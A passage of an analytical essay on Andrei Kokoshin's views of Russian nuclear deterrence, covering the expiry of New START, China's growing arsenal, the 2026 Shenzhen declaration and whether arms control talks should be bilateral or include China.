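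Kokoshin clearly shares part of this view. He writes in his own voice that the West is waging economic and psychological war on Russia, and a proxy war through Ukraine. He also says that Russian deterrence is mainly defensive and that Russia wants to preserve strategic stability. He uses the word "demagogic" himself when introducing Putin's remark about American offers. His position on the single package is less certain. He quotes the condition without objecting to it, but he doesn't argue for it or say what the package should contain. He calls another of Putin's statements well-founded elsewhere, but makes no such comment here. He seems to be reporting the condition as official policy, with sympathy.

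If missile defence, conventional missiles, space and the war in Ukraine have to be settled as a package, a deadlock over one of them can block a data exchange that both sides would otherwise accept. Kokoshin's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis supports separating issues. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missiles first, negotiated over the Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba later, and kept the American promise to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey out of the public part of the deal. Similarly, the two sides signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles once Moscow stopped tying cuts to SDI.

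Russia replies that separate deals usually cover what is easy to agree on and leave out the weapons that worry it most, above all missile defences and long-range conventional missiles. The 1972 agreements lend this some support. They dealt with missiles and defences separately, so the United States could later leave the ABM Treaty and still pursue limits on Russian missiles. Kokoshin wrote in 2012 that the withdrawal was still damaging relations. Under a single treaty, the United States could still have withdrawn, but it would also have lost the limits on Russian missiles.

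Moscow therefore has good reason to want offence and defence negotiated together in a treaty that limits weapons. The case for tying confidence-building measures to that negotiation is much weaker. It makes little sense to delay a hotline or regular calls between chiefs of staff until the larger negotiation succeeds, since they are most useful when it has failed. Putin's wording leaves some room for agreeing on such measures separately, because it requires the two sides to discuss the issues together but not necessarily to sign everything at once. Kokoshin doesn't say how he would interpret it.

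Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a principle that Soviet leaders had accepted by the late 1980s. Such a general declaration is easier to agree on than any of the measures above, because it doesn't require the three governments to count, inspect or give up anything.

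## What does he say about China and about treaties after New START?

China joined the Shenzhen declaration, although for years it has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear forces. Kokoshin discusses those forces briefly in his 2024 article and expects their growth to change the strategic balance. He doesn't say what diplomats should do about it.

### A third large arsenal

Kokoshin discusses China in a short survey of how other nuclear powers are modernising. He writes that the United States is only beginning to renew its land, sea and air forces, while China has been very active for several years. China has added missile submarines to its land-based missiles and is close to having a modern air component, with an intercontinental bomber and new cruise missiles. It also has the technology and money to expand its land, sea and air forces fairly quickly. By some estimates, he says, Chinese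 strategic forces could reach the present American and Russian level within this decade. That would create a "radically different" military and political situation, with many effects on strategic stability that are still hard to predict.

Kokoshin doesn't name the estimates or say what they measure. In *Triangularity of Nuclear Arms Control*, a 2021 article from a Moscow research institute, Savelyev cites independent estimates for April 2020 of 320 Chinese warheads, 3,800 American and 4,312 Russian. China would need about five times as many warheads to match the 1,550 that New START let each side deploy, and at least twelve times as many to match either country's full stockpile. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted only that China would at least double its stockpile in ten years. If Kokoshin meant missiles and bombers instead of warheads, the gap may be smaller,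 because New START allowed only 700 of those.

His alarm seems at first to conflict with his 2013 argument that, within certain limits, differences in arsenal size stop mattering, but a third large arsenal creates a problem that two don't. If three rivals have 1,500 warheads each, and each insists on matching the other two combined, each will want 3,000. Once all three have 3,000, each will want 6,000, so no ceiling would satisfy them all. Kokoshin's approach could avoid this escalation, because he thinks a country needs enough warheads that will survive an attack and reach their targets, however many its rivals own. Even so, a country that fired all its surviving warheads at one attacker would have none left to deter the other, so its planners would probably want more than they needed against a single opponent.

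Russia doesn't officially treat China as an opponent, so China's build-up would affect Moscow mostly indirectly. Sokov (2026), in *End of New START*, a commentary for a Vienna research centre, notes that the United States may expand its strategic forces in response to China. Russian planners would have to count any new American missiles, because those meant to deter Beijing can usually be aimed at Russia too. Deep Cuts' *After the New START treaty*, a fact sheet on options for a follow-on agreement, warns of a three-way arms race that starts this way.

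### How New START ended

New START allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped long before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, still accepting the numerical limits but no longer exchanging data or admitting inspectors. The United States objected that the treaty had no provision for suspension, while Russia based the suspension on the general law of treaties.

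In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, and invited the United States to do the same. President Trump called the idea "good", but later said that "if it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. There was a precedent in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to respect the 1979 SALT II treaty, which had never entered into force, while they negotiated its successor.

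Sokov judges that Putin's offer was largely symbolic but had no discernible downsides. It might have added a little predictability for a few years, and it would have eased complaints from countries without nuclear weapons, which were due to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring. He is probably right that the offer was largely symbolic, because without inspections neither side could have checked the limit of 1,550 warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. But Washington had a reason to hesitate if it expected to need more warheads because of China, since even an informal promise to Russia would have been awkward to drop later.

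The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). A day later the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that both sides had recognised at talks in Abu Dhabi that they needed to start negotiations as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Kremlin* (2026). By August negotiations had not started, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant described Washington as wanting a "better" deal that included China.

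Russian officials kept calling for dialogue while doubting that it would happen. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, reported American signals of interest in discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone. In remarks published by Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he added that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia. On 20 October Peskov called for an urgent resumption of talks. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he told reporters that the lack of any treaty was extremely dangerous and that the two sides should start early because the negotiations would be long. The same day, Vedomosti reported Ryabkov's view that the preconditions for a bilateral dialogue did not yet exist. The two statements are compatible, since a government can want talks and still dislike the terms on offer, but they left it unclear whether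 Moscow would accept an American invitation.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they committed to maintaining strategic stability but didn't define it. They restated the principle that nuclear war must never be fought and said that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contains no limits on weapons and doesn't mention artificial intelligence, although Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

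Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) quotes William Yang of the International Crisis Group, who thought China had avoided committing to a three-way nuclear negotiation that it considers unfair.

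The next day Ryabkov acknowledged that the summit might become a starting point. But according to the state news agency RIA Novosti, he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three. Kommersant reported that he also said it would be rash to define stability by nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing. Kokoshin, who views strategic stability broadly, would probably agree with that last remark. No talks appear to have followed by early December.

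### Bilateral limits first, or talks with China?

Trump has wanted China in nuclear talks since his first term. The best argument for including it starts from a forecast like Kokoshin's. If China is going to have as many strategic weapons as Russia, a treaty between Washington and Moscow would leave a third of the three countries' forces unlimited. The United States would be bound while one of its two main rivals kept building, and a future president might leave the treaty for that reason alone. Another reason to bring China in early is that it is easier to persuade a government not to build missiles than to scrap ones it has just paid for.

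Some American and Chinese specialists think Beijing could gain from such talks. Savelyev cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state, who suggested that China might discuss limits on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles because it faced the deployment of very capable American ones. Another idea is a common ceiling that counts intermediate-range and strategic missiles together. China has many intermediate-range missiles and relatively few strategic ones, so the three countries would start from more equal positions.

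Savelyev thinks these proposals overlook how China protects its nuclear forces. The superpowers deterred each other partly by displaying their weapons, and Kokoshin's "strategic gestures" continue that tradition. China instead hides its weapons in a network of tunnels and among mock silos, so an attacker can't be sure of finding them all. It has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so some of them must be able to survive an attack to deter anyone.

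A treaty with inspections would remove much of this protection. China would have to give the locations of its missiles, report when it moved them and let foreign officers into the tunnels. An attacker that knew where all 320 warheads were could aim two of its own at each, using 640, and still have 910 of the 1,550 that New START allowed, while China might have almost nothing left to fire back. Even the mild rules of 1972 would cause trouble, because they prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites.

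According to Savelyev, China could respond by building many more mobile and submarine-launched missiles, or by preparing to launch on warning. Launching on warning would require keeping missiles on high alert with warheads mounted, and American submarine-launched missiles with short flight times might still arrive before China gave the order to fire. He concludes that China would have to abandon its no-first-use promise. A treaty meant to reduce the danger of nuclear war could therefore lead a third country to keep its forces on the kind of high alert that worried Kokoshin in his work on accidental war.

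This is a strong argument for starting with the United States and Russia, which have experience inspecting each other's missiles. China wants the other two to come down to roughly its level before it joins, which would take much longer. If that condition covered all nuclear warheads, Savelyev calculates, they would have to give up at least 90 per cent of theirs.

But Savelyev was writing about a China with some 300 warheads. If Kokoshin's forecast comes true, his argument will be much weaker. With several times as many warheads, some of them on submarines at sea, China could reveal the size of its forces, and even the location of its silos, without inviting a disarming strike. It would also have reached "comparable" levels without any cuts by the United States or Russia, but any agreement would then start from a much higher total.

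A short bilateral agreement could meet part of each side's concern if it let the United States and Russia reopen the limits once Chinese forces passed a stated size. They would have to estimate that size from the outside and would probably disagree about it, but arguing over the estimate would be better than having no limits while everyone waits for China.

Moscow has a separate reason not to press China. It used to say that New START should be the last bilateral treaty and that other nuclear powers should join the process. In November 2019 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov changed this position and said that Russia respected China's refusal and that making Chinese consent a precondition looked "openly provocative". Savelyev thinks this policy is reasonable. A three-way treaty would mean that Russia officially, if only formally, regarded China as it regards the United States, as a partner or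 even a potential adversary whose nuclear forces it has to balance, and that China regarded Russia the same way. Neither government wants to describe the relationship that way, even if officers in both countries have to think about it.

Russia is less tactful about Britain and France. Peskov said in October that the talks were a matter for Russia and the United States, but he recalled Putin's view that they could not ignore the European arsenals, above all the British and French ones. Both countries are formal American allies, so Russian planners have reason to add their warheads to the American total. The American case for counting China is similar, except that China has no comparable alliance with Moscow. If each side insisted on its own addition, the talks would have five parties, and China and France could each hold up an agreement on Russian and American missiles.

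Sokov expects future talks to include China and probably Britain and France, and to cover missile defences, long-range conventional weapons and possibly space systems. He considers a single treaty covering all of this unrealistic and expects several linked agreements with different legal status. The last multilateral treaty of this sort he can cite is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It gave Japan a smaller quota of battleships than Britain or the United States, and Japan later abandoned the naval limits, partly because it resented the lower rank. A treaty that permanently ranked China below the United States and Russia might fail for the same reason.

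In the meantime he recommends measures that don't require anyone to change their forces. London and Paris should have secure lines to Moscow, and preferably to Beijing, as good as the one between Moscow and Washington. Governments could also notify each other when they concentrate long-range conventional weapons, since a rival might mistake this for preparations for a first strike. China may be reluctant, because it tends to rely on policies, such as a promise of no first use, more than on technical arrangements to reduce risk. The Soviet Union took a similar view in the early 1970s, and the Nixon administration overcame this by agreeing on broad principles and practical measures together. The same approach is at least possible now, because the Shenzhen declaration contains a principle and promises a dialogue.

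### Kokoshin's own position

The 2024 article proposes neither three-way talks nor a successor to New START. Kokoshin describes modernisation by other "key nuclear powers" but names only the United States and China, and he doesn't discuss whether Britain and France should join any negotiation. He may have done so elsewhere.

His practical proposals weakly suggest that he favours bilateral talks. The military contacts that he and his co-authors recommended in 2021 were to begin with Russia and the United States, and the missile defences that concern him are American. But his 2013 advice on preventing accidental war applied to every nuclear power. The forecast of a "radically different" situation could also support an argument that China should take part, but he doesn't make that argument. He may be following the official policy of not pressing Beijing, or the question may simply fall outside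 the article's subject, Russian deterrence. Savelyev's views can't be used to infer Kokoshin's on this question, because the work they appear to have written together in 2009 was on Russia's military doctrine.

Kokoshin finished the article before Putin made his offer, and he has no known comments from 2025 or 2026 on the offer, the end of New START or the Shenzhen meeting. His views on the period after the treaty can therefore only be inferred from his earlier writing. His confidence in Russia's forces suggests that he would worry less than Sokov about the loss of numerical limits. He also quotes Putin's assurance from 2020 that Russia doesn't intend to be drawn into an exhausting arms race and has no need to be. At that time New START still limited American forces and China had only a few hundred warheads, which made the assurance easier to give.
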